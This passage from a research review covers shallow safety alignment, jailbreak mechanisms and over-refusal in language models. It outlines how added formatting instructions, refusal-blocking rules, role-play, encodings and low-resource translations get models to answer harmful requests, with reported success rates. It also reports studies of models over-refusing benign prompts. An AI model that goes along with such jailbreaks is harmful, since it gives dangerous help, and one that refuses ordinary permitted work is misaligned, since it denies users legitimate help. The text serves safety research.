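Young calls shallow alignment the optimal solution to standard objectives when harm has a short horizon. The two-token example shows how much this condition matters. In Rafailov and colleagues' exact solution, the best policy multiplies the probability of every harmful reply by exp(−λ) and rescales. With λ = 3, the chance of harm after compliance would fall from 0.9 to about 0.31, however rarely the model complied, so a perfectly optimised model would be safer at the second token as well as the first.

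The fading signal slows learning at the second token. The harm gradient and the KL penalty there both shrink in proportion to the number of replies that reach that token, so the balance between them stays the same. But real training uses a limited number of samples and may stop long before the second token reaches that balance. When the opening doesn't settle whether a reply is harmful, a shallow result therefore reflects unfinished training rather than the objective itself.

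### From gradients to measured divergence

Young also connects harm information to the KL measurements. For small λ, the divergence between the tuned and base models at position t is at most proportional to λ²I_t, so it must be small wherever harm information is small. Because this is only an upper bound, a position with a lot of harm information may still show little divergence.

This result requires λ to be small, but the zero-gradient theorem does not. In the earlier invented example, teaching a model to refuse a harmful request took a reward gap of 6.84β, or λ = 6.84. That is well outside the range where the approximation is reliable.

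The result also assumes that each position has its own parameters, whereas a real network uses the same weights at every position. Young drops this assumption in an appendix. Training that changes the weights to alter the first token then also affects later tokens, so the later divergence can be above zero. This version better fits the divergence of 0.5 nats that Bach and colleagues measured later in the reply.

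Young proves that these side effects are uncorrelated with harm beyond the horizon, which is true almost by definition because harm no longer varies there. The appendix's more useful prediction is that, given a harmful opening, the tuned model should be about as unlikely to start refusing as the base model, even at positions where their token predictions differ. The proof does not guarantee this, because it averages over openings that the tuned model produces itself, and shared weights might make the model somewhat more likely to refuse after openings that someone else supplies. To test the prediction, researchers would need to compare the two models' probabilities of refusal tokens at each position, not only the divergence between the models.

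### Continuations that the base model already knows

Supervised tuning and DPO use fixed replies, so Young's theorem about sampled replies does not cover them. Lyu and colleagues offer an explanation for these two methods, starting from the observation that a base model can continue both refusals and harmful answers once they have begun. They call this tendency autoregressive consistency. In its strict form, for any small number ε there is a position after which the base model gives every next token of the reply a probability above 1 − ε.

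Training on a token changes the model little if the model already gives that token a high probability. The network computes a raw score for each token in the vocabulary, then converts these scores to probabilities. The gradient of the supervised loss with respect to the correct token's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the first token of a refusal has a probability of 0.05, the gradient has size 0.95, compared with 0.01 for a later token with a probability of 0.99. So even though the loss counts every token equally, the opening tokens of a refusal get the largest corrections.

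Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for the whole vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and a matrix A records how much each probability responds to each score. The squared size of this matrix, the sum of its squared entries, obeys

$$\|A\|_F^2 \;\le\; 1 - p^2 \;<\; 2\epsilon$$

when p is above 1 − ε. They also assume that the scores respond to the weights by no more than a fixed amount. A small change in the weights then has little effect on the probabilities at later positions, and those positions add little to the training gradient.

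The same reasoning applies to DPO, whose gradient combines terms for the tokens of the preferred refusal with terms of opposite sign for the tokens of the rejected harmful answer. If the base model predicts the later tokens of the harmful answer confidently, they contribute little to the gradient, even though they are in the training pairs. Their presence there makes DPO hard to explain by missing examples alone.

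DPO's training signal can also weaken during training. For each pair of replies, DPO multiplies every token's gradient term by the same factor, which starts at 0.5 and falls as the model learns to favor the preferred reply over the rejected one. In the invented example, changing only the opening raises the log-odds of refusal by 6.84, which lowers the factor to about 0.34 when β is 0.1 and about 0.03 when β is 0.5. This change can therefore remove much of the training signal for the rest of the reply, but how much depends on β.

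The evidence supports a weaker form of autoregressive consistency than the proof assumes. When Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probabilities on their 256 pairs of replies, the values rose early and then settled at around 0.5, not close to 1. They argue that 0.5 is high for an exact token, since there are usually several ways to say the same thing, and they say the result supports a "soft" form of the assumption.

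At p = 0.5, however, the bound on the matrix is 0.75, which is uninformative because the squared size of a softmax matrix can never exceed 0.25. The bound becomes useful only when p is above about 0.87. The simpler quantity 1 − p is still useful at p = 0.5, where it gives a push about half as large as that on a very unexpected token.

Replies also contain many more later tokens than early ones. If the model gives each later token a probability of 0.99, a hundred of them would together push the model about as hard as one unexpected opening token. At a probability of 0.5, their combined push could be about fifty times larger, although pushes in different directions may partly cancel. The measurements therefore support the claim that learning per token declines along the reply, but not that it stops at some point.

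Lyu and colleagues extend the argument from one training step to many, under more restrictive assumptions. Their theorem requires a learning rate low enough that the probabilities of later tokens change by no more than a chosen amount over the whole run. It also assumes that training has taught the model to refuse at the start of its response, but does not show that updates within this limit would be enough to teach it that.

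Even so, autoregressive consistency helps explain why Lin and colleagues found the early concentration on everyday instructions, which missing refusal examples do not explain. Ordinary replies also become easier to predict as they go on, so we would expect the same pattern even when a request is harmless.

### Do gradients weaken with distance?

Bach and colleagues attribute this pattern to the sequential structure of the training loss, and give two reasons why training should affect later tokens less. First, later tokens depend on more context, and the signal, they argue, becomes diluted as it passes through more complex attention computations. Second, an early token influences every later prediction, so the parts of the network that process it receive gradients from many terms of the loss, while a late token affects few predictions besides its own.

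The first reason is doubtful for transformers, the type of network these models use. Attention connects each position directly to every earlier one, so the gradient of the loss at the 300th token passes back through the same number of layers as the gradient at the first. A longer context may make a token's gradient smaller or larger, depending on the token and what the model has already learned.

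Early positions do receive extra gradients, but this does not obviously favour learning to refuse at the start. Those gradients come from the losses of later tokens, and they adjust the network to predict those later tokens better. Both reasons would also apply to pretraining. If sequential training left later positions badly undertrained, it should have done so in pretraining too, yet base models learn to predict tokens deep inside long documents.

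Bach and colleagues define a gradient size for each position, but their evidence is mainly KL divergence and counts of base-favoured tokens, which describe the model after training. Qi and colleagues measured gradients by position in a different setting, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful answers to study how safety tuning comes undone. The gradients were much larger at the first few tokens, but so was the loss, because a safety-tuned model assigns low probability to the opening of a harmful answer. The higher loss can explain the larger gradients without any weakening over distance. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare early and late tokens to which the model assigns equal probability.

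### How early does a preference show?

Several of these explanations would be more convincing if the information that separates a good reply from a bad one came early in the replies used for training. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Shallow Preference Signals*. They kept only the first part of both replies in each preference pair, trained reward models on the shortened pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. The reward models started from Gemma 2B, a small Google model. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred reply higher, so random guessing gives 50%. These are the results on RewardBench's safety questions.

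| Training data | Whole reply | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 82.2% | 80.7% | 79.5% | 81.6% | 80.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 74.2% | 76.3% | 78.5% | 73.8% | 67.6% |
| RLHFlow | 67.3% | 66.2% | 64.4% | 59.9% | 60.8% |
| SHP (written by people) | 79.1% | 80.5% | 78.3% | 77.0% | 75.9% |

Reward models trained on a quarter of each Skywork reply lost only about two percentage points. The losses were larger for UltraFeedback and RLHFlow. Language models wrote the replies in these three datasets. To check whether that caused the pattern, the researchers added SHP, which has replies and preferences from people, and the result was similar.

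They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on shortened Skywork pairs. A GPT-4o judge compared the resulting models with a baseline on general instructions. The length-adjusted win rate was 21.5% before training, 24.9% after training on whole replies and 25.2% after training on the first halves. After training on only the first quarters, it was 21.1%, no better than before training.

The study shows that the first half of a reply often contains most of what preference training uses. But even a quarter of the 325-token Llama 2 refusal quoted by Qi and colleagues would be about 80 tokens, far more than "a few tokens". The study also doesn't show that the opening determines the quality of the reply. A clumsy first paragraph may predict a bad second one without determining it, whereas Young's theorem requires that later tokens no longer affect the harm score. The results are more relevant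 to Young's point about reward models. A reward model that can learn to judge safety from the opening may rely on it, and reinforcement learning would then do little to change what follows.

Qi, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that DPO's own limitations could explain their DPO results. The algorithm may learn poorly from later tokens even when those tokens contain useful information, and autoregressive consistency would be one reason for this. Their study of the data cannot rule out this explanation.

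### What would have to change?

The explanations apply to different kinds of training and rest on different assumptions.

| Explanation | Source of training replies | Small updates? | Separate parameters per position? | Harm settled early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing examples and penalties (Qi and colleagues) | People or the model itself | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Harm horizon (Young) | The model itself | Only for the KL bound | Only for the simpler KL bound | Needed for a zero gradient |
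| Autoregressive consistency (Lyu and colleagues) | Fixed data | Needed over many steps | Not needed | Not needed, but later tokens must be predictable |
| Gradient decay (Bach and colleagues) | Any | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

The first three explanations are compatible and would reinforce one another in a typical training sequence. Supervised tuning on fixed refusals changes the first tokens most, because the base model can already continue a refusal once it has started. By the time reinforcement learning begins, the model seldom complies with a plain harmful prompt, so few of its sampled replies have harmful openings for the reward to correct. Gradient decay adds little to this account unless someone shows that it remains after controlling for token predictability.

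If the reward determines where training acts, then settling the reward at a later token should shift the change in the model to later tokens. *ShallowDefend* comes close to testing this. Its model assesses the conversation and states a decision to comply or refuse before it replies. In one version, a simple rule sets the reward by checking whether the decision matches the known nature of the conversation and whether a reply follows. Almost nothing after the decision can affect this reward, so by Young's theorem the horizon is at the decision, not at the first token. This matches the peak in divergence near the decision.

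The researchers could even exclude every token after the decision from the gradient, because the reply follows from the decision. When they forced the model to write a decision to refuse, it gave a safe reply in every case, even before training. This fits both explanations, that the reward determines where learning happens and that the model's existing ability to continue a text produces the rest of the reply.

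Dividing the reward more finely would not be enough to make training act more on later tokens. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) splits the reward for a reply into parts, so that the training signal for each token depends only on the parts still to come. This reduces noise in the gradient, especially for early tokens. But if the parts add up to the same total and each depends only on the text so far, the average gradient stays the same, for the same reason that the mismatched pairs drop out of Young's derivation. To increase the average gradient for later tokens, developers have to change what the total reward depends on or which openings the model trains on.

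Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) found in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* that the choice of training objective also changes which layers and components compute a refusal, but they did not compare token positions.

Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however good the optimisation. The theorem supports this only when the opening of a reply already determines its harm score. In other cases, the depth of alignment depends on the objective and the data. Alignment is likely to be shallow when few training replies open harmfully and then refuse, and the score depends mostly on how a reply begins. Developers can change both conditions, for example by training the model to refuse after harmful openings that it would rarely write itself.

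## Do jailbreaks work because training goals conflict?

If safety tuning works mainly through the first tokens of a reply, a jailbreak only has to change how the reply starts. In 2023, Wei and colleagues used competing objectives to explain how an added instruction changed the start of GPT-4's reply in the stop-sign example. The goals of continuing text, following instructions and refusing harmful requests rarely conflict on an ordinary question. But a user can write a prompt for which refusing would serve the first two goals poorly, and the model may then answer even though the request is harmful.

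Wei and colleagues described a jailbreak that works in two steps. First, the prompt includes an instruction that looks harmless by itself, usually about the form of the reply, but that a normal refusal would break. Because training has penalised the model for ignoring harmless instructions, this instruction makes the tokens that usually begin a refusal less likely. Second, once the reply has begun as an answer, the model tends to continue it coherently.

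The first step is easiest to follow in log-odds. If p is the probability of a refusal opening, its log-odds ℓ are

$$\ell = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\ell}}$$

In a simple model, separate influences on the opening of a response add up in log-odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plain harmful prompt gives a refusal log-odds of +4, a probability of 98.2%. Adding an instruction that contributes −5 brings the total to −1 and lowers the probability of refusal to 26.9%. The request's harmfulness still contributes +4, but the instruction outweighs it.

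### The experiments of 2023

Wei and colleagues tested the idea on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and on Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They collected 32 harmful prompts from the two companies' safety testing, all of which the developers had specifically tried to block. They tried each prompt with 30 methods, including a control that left it unchanged. GPT-4 answered one of the 32 unchanged prompts and Claude v1.3 answered none. A second set contained 317 prompts written by GPT-4 that both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 refused when asked plainly. The researchers did not look at this set until they had finished collecting data, and they ran only the three strongest attacks on it.

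For every curated prompt, at least one attack worked on each model. On the held-out set, at least one of the three attacks worked for 96% of prompts on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude v1.3. These totals are poor evidence for competing objectives in particular, because the strongest attacks also used unusual encodings, whose success Wei and colleagues attribute to mismatched generalisation. The totals also count a prompt as a success if any one of several attempts works.

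The ablations, which changed one part of an attack and kept the rest, are more informative. One attack added an instruction about the form of the reply, and GPT-4 answered 22% of the curated prompts, compared with 6% when the instruction was replaced with a neutral one of the same kind. A second attack added rules that made a refusal hard to phrase, and GPT-4 answered 25%, compared with none when the rules were inverted. There were 32 prompts, so the first difference is seven answers against two, which could be chance. The second is eight against none, which is harder to explain by chance. On Claude v1.3, the first attack failed with either instruction, while inverting the rules in the second reduced its success rate from 16% to zero.

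The altered instructions looked much like the originals, so an unfamiliar layout alone cannot have caused the answers; the content of the instructions mattered. However, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly because they had no access to the models' weights or training data.

The success rates are out of date because they describe three models from the spring of 2023, and developers have since had more than three years to train against the attacks. Even then, results varied widely between models. One popular role-play attack got answers to 97% of the curated prompts from GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75% from GPT-4 and none from Claude v1.3. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's jailbreak tests on cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These prompts differ from those of 2023, so the two sets of figures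 don't show a trend.

Wei and colleagues also argued that larger models would not solve the problem, because the conflict lies in the training objective. For example, the penalty for drifting from the reference model works against safety at any model size. OpenAI attributes Astra's improvement to new training techniques, so the improvement does not contradict this argument. But it does show that developers have a lot of room for improvement even if the objective contains a conflict.

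### Over-refusal as the price of safety

If the training goals conflict, training a model harder for safety should make it less helpful on some requests. There is weak evidence of this in the 2023 data. Claude v1.3 resisted all the role-play attacks, but it also refused a harmless control request placed in the same role-play prompts.

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested how the amount of safety data affects both harmful replies and excess caution. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions and tuned LLaMA 7B, an early open-weight base model from Meta, on each mixture. Without safety examples, 44 of the 50 replies to malicious instructions that they checked by hand were unsafe. Adding 500 to 1,000 examples (2.4% to 4.8% of the mixture) was enough to make the replies substantially less harmful. With 2,000 examples (about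 9%), the model was overly cautious on more than half of 50 safe prompts that resembled unsafe ones, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. Scores on standard benchmarks of ability hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed this excess caution.

Bianchi and colleagues changed the number of safety examples and their share of the data together. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) kept the number fixed in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*. They trained a small Brazilian-Portuguese model on 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful replies, and varied only the amount of general instruction data. When general data made up 10% of the mixture, the model refused 32.4% of benign test prompts. At 50% it refused 5.9%, and at 60% it refused 11.8%. It refused every harmful test prompt when general data made up 30% or less of the mixture, and between 87.5% and 93.8% of them above that. The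 test had only 34 benign and 16 harmful prompts, with one training run per mixture. The rise at 60% is only two prompts, but the earlier fall, from eleven wrongly refused prompts to two, is more convincing. The same refusals can produce very different amounts of over-refusal, depending on what else the model is trained on.

Reinforcement learning also shows this pattern. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), OpenAI researchers varied the ratio of prompts the model should refuse to prompts it should answer, and found a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal. But the best ratio varies. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) reports the best balance with 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 examples meant to reduce over-refusal, a far higher share of safety data than Bianchi and colleagues needed. *DataRx* (2026) reports that data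 mixtures that made models safer generally also made them refuse more benign prompts. However, adding more examples from one safety collection, BeaverTails, made models less safe, which the researchers attribute to noisy examples.

Training directly on jailbreak prompts makes this drawback much larger. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already safety-tuned. They had the model answer thousands of jailbreak prompts 64 times each, then trained it further on the prompts it most often answered harmfully, paired with its own safe replies.

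| Further training on | Harmful jailbreak prompts answered | Benign prompts that look like jailbreaks, refused | Plain benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Plain benign prompts | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest jailbreak prompts | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Hardest jailbreak prompts and as many benign look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |

If every reply that was not harmful counts as a refusal, training on jailbreak prompts alone raised the log-odds of refusal by about 1.8 for harmful jailbreak prompts and 2.9 for their benign look-alikes. Adding the look-alikes to the training data reduced these increases to about 0.9 and 1.2. By this measure, both runs made the model more likely to refuse either kind of prompt, but neither made it better at telling them apart.

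### Can a model refuse better without refusing more?

This kind of trade-off can arise without conflicting goals, because any imperfect detector produces one. A smoke alarm that cannot distinguish burnt toast from a house fire will miss some fires or go off for toast, depending on its sensitivity, even though nobody wants either error. If over-refusal comes from poor detection, better training data should reduce it with little loss of safety.

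Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, traced the errors to harmless parts of the harmful training requests. A request for help in making a fake testimonial video, for instance, also contains a polite phrase and the idea of making a video. If the model sees such a request only with a refusal, it may come to associate all of these with refusing. The usual training loss has the form

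$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_{\text{harmful}} l(x_h, y_{\text{refuse}}) + (1-\alpha)\sum_{\text{benign}} l(x_b, y_{\text{answer}})$$

where l is the loss on one example and α sets how much the refusals count. Xue and colleagues used GPT-4o to strip the harmful content from each training request, then tested a Llama 3 model on the harmless remainders. Before safety tuning it refused 3.6% of them. Afterwards it refused all of them with α at 1, and still 71.4% with α at 0.2. When the researchers paraphrased the remainders so loosely that some details disappeared, the second figure fell to 45.4%.

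They then used such harmless remainders to create 248 benign training examples and compared them with about 22,000 general instructions. The tuned model refused 95.8% of a set of school mathematics problems when trained with the general instructions, but only 1.0% when trained with the 248 matched examples. On a collection of benign prompts chosen to provoke refusals, the rate fell from 99.9% to 59.2%. Safety fell slightly, with harmful answers on one test set rising from 1.4% to 8.0%. The researchers counted refusals by phrase matching, which seems unlikely to explain such a large difference on the mathematics problems.

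The wording of refusals in the training data also affects how models respond. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tuned base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, and changed only the safety replies. In one version, each reply began with a stock refusal and then gave the reason; in another, it gave only the reason. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of XSTest's safe prompts after training on the first version and 71% after training on the second. Average compliance on four jailbreak benchmarks stayed about the same, at 21% and 20%, but compliance on one set of plain harmful prompts rose from 2% to 6%. Moving the stock refusal to the end of the reply, instead of removing it, raised the share of safe prompts answered to 60%. Apparently, a fixed opening makes it easy for a model to link refusing with surface features of a request, while giving a specific reason requires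 it to process what the request is about.

Stock refusals cannot be the whole cause of over-refusal. *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024) describes a method that trains without refusal examples, and over-refusal still grew as the models became safer. Lambert holds developers responsible, since they set the balance between safety and other abilities through their data and guidelines, and notes that over-refusal has become less prominent since 2023. The experiments on data support this view, because most of the over-refusal in them depended on which benign examples a model had seen, and developers can change those examples.

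Some researchers have looked for the conflict in the gradients. If the gradient for a user's task and the gradient for safety have a negative cosine similarity, a small step that improves one makes the other worse. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports negative values in a large fraction of training steps, but two unrelated gradients would also give a negative value about half the time by chance. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a similarity of 0.02, effectively zero, when the task data contain nothing harmful, and a conflict that grows with the share of harmful examples. The two goals therefore seem to conflict on particular requests, as Wei and colleagues supposed, rather than whenever a model learns ordinary tasks.

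### One reward for both goals

OpenAI has tried to reduce the conflict by changing what counts as a good reply. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the older approach as a choice between full compliance and outright refusal, based on the user's apparent intent. This works badly for dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. The paper gives an example of two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting pyrotechnics. OpenAI's o3 answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

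Safe-completion training judges the reply instead. A model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a limited answer without dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one grader then scores the reply's safety s from 0 to 1 and another scores its helpfulness h from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A refusal can count as helpful if the model explains why it is refusing and points the user to something useful, so refusing no longer means losing all credit for helpfulness.

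To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion version was safer than the refusal-trained version on dual-use requests and about as safe on benign and malicious ones, though slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit activity. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the two on 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of the safe-completion replies safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained ones. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained reply more helpful in 30%. OpenAI used the method in GPT-5, which was also safer than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but those two models differ in many ways other than their safety training.

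Whether the product removes the conflict depends on the request. These invented scores are for replies to a dual-use question.

| Reply | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Safe general guidance | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Detailed answer, graded a mild violation | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Fully detailed answer, graded a severe violation | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

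The second row is an improvement because a safe reply now earns most of what a helpful one can. The conflict returns in the third row, where a reply that is 50% more helpful earns a higher reward even though it is 30% less safe. The trade-off remains, but the formula sets how much extra helpfulness is needed to offset a loss of safety, and developers can raise that amount by making s fall faster for mild violations. The reward also depends on the graders. If a jailbreak led the safety grader to score a severe violation at 0.7, the reply in the last row would earn the highest reward. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* reports, somewhat encouragingly, that larger graders reduced over-refusal while safety stayed about constant.

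Other methods keep the two goals separate and manage the conflict between them. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) proposes a training rule that adjusts the goals' gradients when they oppose each other. The rule provably approaches a point where no small change would improve every goal at once. The goals still conflict at that point, so someone has to decide which matters more.

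Safe-completion training also does not address the second step of the 2023 hypothesis, because no choice of reward directly removes a model's tendency to continue what it has begun. Yuan and colleagues sorted their prompts by intent rather than by whether they were jailbreaks, so their results do not show how well the method protects against an instruction that changes the opening of the response.

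### What developers report in 2026

Recent system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's safety, show a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering benign ones in some tests but not in others. In tests of its coding assistant on cybersecurity tasks, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more benign ones. However, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 had a high rate of harmless replies to harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. The trade-off seems to persist mainly in areas such as cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders use the same knowledge.

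In those areas, developers increasingly rely on systems outside the model to help decide which requests to refuse. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Anthropic has released the same model in two forms, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that the generally available Fable has additional safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. For the earlier Fable 5, separate classifiers detected risky requests and passed them to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no such handover. But DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators counted refusals on about 35% of tasks in one benchmark of long professional tasks. Some of these were science questions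 that the system had flagged as biology or cybersecurity. Yet Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for the same model on its usage-policy, wellbeing and bias tests. A product's refusal rate may therefore reflect its filters more than the model's tuning.

### Outweighed or unrecognised?

Under the competing-objectives hypothesis, a successfully jailbroken model still registers the harm and answers anyway. In the invented example, the request keeps its +4 and the instruction subtracts 5. If the added text instead made the request look like fiction or coursework, and so lowered the contribution of harm from +4 to −1, the probability of refusal would again be 26.9%. An observer could not tell these cases apart from the replies alone, or by removing the added text, which would restore the refusal in both.

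Researchers' definitions do not always separate conflicting goals from successful disguises either. In *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025) see competing objectives wherever a reply would be both helpful and harmful. One of their examples is a harmful request disguised as an educational question. It may work because the model's goals conflict, but it could just as well work because the model does not recognize the request as harmful. The pyrotechnics example looks like a successful disguise. In its reasoning before replying, o3 treated the first prompt as a technical calculation and the second as a request for dangerous instructions.

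The hypothesis also predicts that models that follow instructions more faithfully should be easier to jailbreak, other things being equal. Bianchi and colleagues make this argument about models with no safety training. The 2023 results can't show whether it also holds for safety-trained models, because GPT-4 resisted role-play attacks better than GPT-3.5 Turbo but had also received more effective safety training. A fair test would vary the amount of instruction training and keep the safety data the same.

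Over-refusal only partly supports the idea that training goals conflict. It shows that safety and helpfulness trade off, but the experiments with matched benign examples suggest that much of the trade-off comes from models failing to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The results from Gupta and colleagues also suggest this, because their model learned to resist jailbreaks largely by refusing whatever looked like one, rather than by keeping to its assessment of the request despite the jailbreak. The inverted rules of 2023 remain the best behavioural evidence for a conflict, since they changed the instruction but not the harmful request. To establish that the model had recognised the harm while it answered, researchers would have to measure its activations during the jailbreak.

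## Do jailbreaks work because safety data covers less ground than instruction data?

Some jailbreaks change only the form of a request, for example by translating or encoding it, and add no instruction that competes with refusing. Wei and colleagues explain these cases with their second hypothesis, mismatched generalisation. Pretraining and instruction tuning use text in many languages, formats and styles, while safety examples come from a narrower range. A model can therefore learn to follow requests written in a given form without learning to refuse harmful ones written the same way.

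The hypothesis requires that the model's abilities generalise to a new form of request but its refusals do not. A gap in the safety data does not guarantee this, because refusals generalise too. For example, a model tuned on English refusals may well refuse in French. The hypothesis does not predict how far refusals will generalise, so it is easier to apply to a jailbreak that has already worked than to test beforehand. Researchers seldom know exactly what the safety data covered, except in synthetic experiments such as one in which Jain and colleagues used task tokens that safety training had left out.

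The evidence in 2023 came from Wei and colleagues, who gave a weaker model and a stronger one 32 harmful prompts in an unusual encoding. The weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, gave unclear replies to 91% of them, apparently because it could not read the encoding. GPT-4 could read it and answered 34%. But the encoding was only part of the cause, since two versions of the attack that kept it but dropped other parts got answers to only 9% and 16% of the prompts.

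Wei and colleagues predicted from such results that scale alone would not close the gap in safety coverage. A larger model can understand prompts in more forms, and its safety training may not cover all of them. They also argued for "safety-capability parity", the idea that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that cannot decode a message cannot recognise the harm in it, and human labellers may struggle with disguised text too. A weak filter could block everything it cannot decode, but it would then also block harmless requests in rare languages and formats.

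### What has happened since 2023

The largest body of evidence concerns languages. According to *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), work on multilingual safety still relies heavily on English-centred data. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, cites an early experiment in which translating prompts into low-resource languages, those with little training text, had a 79% success rate against GPT-4, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages.

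Translation alone now mostly fails to jailbreak commercial models. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested seven of them, and only DeepSeek's gave harmful replies to more than 10% of the prompts in any language. The 2023 prediction concerned scale alone, and developers have since changed their safety training and filters too, so this result does not refute it.

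Open-weight models still show large gaps between languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. In another study, a model half that size from the same family failed to refuse 56.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba. The studies used different judges, so the five-point difference in Yoruba means little, but there is no sign that doubling the model's size helped.

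### Refusal rates by language

The figure for the smaller Qwen model comes from *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026). They tested three models in 23 languages, which they grouped by share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. High-resource languages each make up more than 1% of the archive, and low-resource languages each make up less than 0.1%. The table gives the share of harmful prompts each model refused.

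| Languages | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 high-resource | 85.6% | 83.5% | 94.5% | 87.9% |
| 6 low-resource | 28.8% | 32.5% | 70.3% | 43.9% |

The average for seven languages in between was 78.9%. The models refused only 9.8% of harmless prompts in the low-resource languages, so their refusals had not simply become erratic. Refusal rates also depend on more than how rare a language is on the web. In Swahili, Gemma refused 86.2% of harmful requests, while Llama refused 38.6% and Qwen refused 22.9%.

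*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) is a benchmark of 385 harmful prompts in 18 languages, each paired with a harmless prompt of similar structure. Under plain translation, Llama-3.1-8B refused an average of about 92% of harmful prompts across the five highest-resource languages and 85% in Hindi, but only 3% in Zulu, 2% in Scottish Gaelic and none in Yoruba. Qwen2.5-7B refused 25% in Yoruba, 10% in Scottish Gaelic and 4% in Swahili. Aya-Expanse-8B refused 86% in Korean but 5% in Swahili.

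The benchmark also includes three other kinds of rewriting, such as mixing languages or changing the script. Ifebi and colleagues classified each combination of language and rewriting by whether the model mainly refused, and the table gives the share in which it did.

| Resource tier | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Aya-Expanse-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 80% | 80% | 75% |
| Second | 75% | 88% | 75% |
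| Third | 31% | 50% | 31% |

The sharp drop between the second and third tiers appears in all three models. Results for the lowest tier are harder to interpret because Ifebi and colleagues put Aya's average attack success there at about 35% for plain translation, but also report that Aya mainly complied in 95% of combinations.

Exact refusal rates also depend on the prompts and the judge. Aziz and colleagues found that Llama refused 20.8% of harmful requests in Yoruba, while Ifebi and colleagues found no refusals. Both studies counted refusals, but a reply that does not refuse may still be useless, as Nguyen and colleagues found with translation attacks. Ifebi and colleagues filtered out incoherent replies by checking language, characters and length, but their filter did not check whether a reply answered the question.

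Low-resource languages are rare in pretraining data as well as in safety data, which further complicates the explanation. If a model fails to refuse a harmful request in Yoruba, the failure is mismatched generalisation if the model learned to refuse only in other languages, but not if it understands Yoruba too poorly to identify the request as harmful.

### Is the harm signal missing or too weak?

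Researchers have tried to separate these cases by looking at the models' activations. A harm signal is a pattern in the activations that tracks whether a request is harmful, and a refusal signal is one that makes a refusal more likely when strengthened. Ifebi and colleagues model refusal as a threshold: the model refuses when

$$\hat r \cdot h(x) > \tau$$

where h(x) is the activations for prompt x, r̂ is the direction of the refusal signal and τ is the threshold. A prompt can carry a readable harm signal and still fall short of τ.

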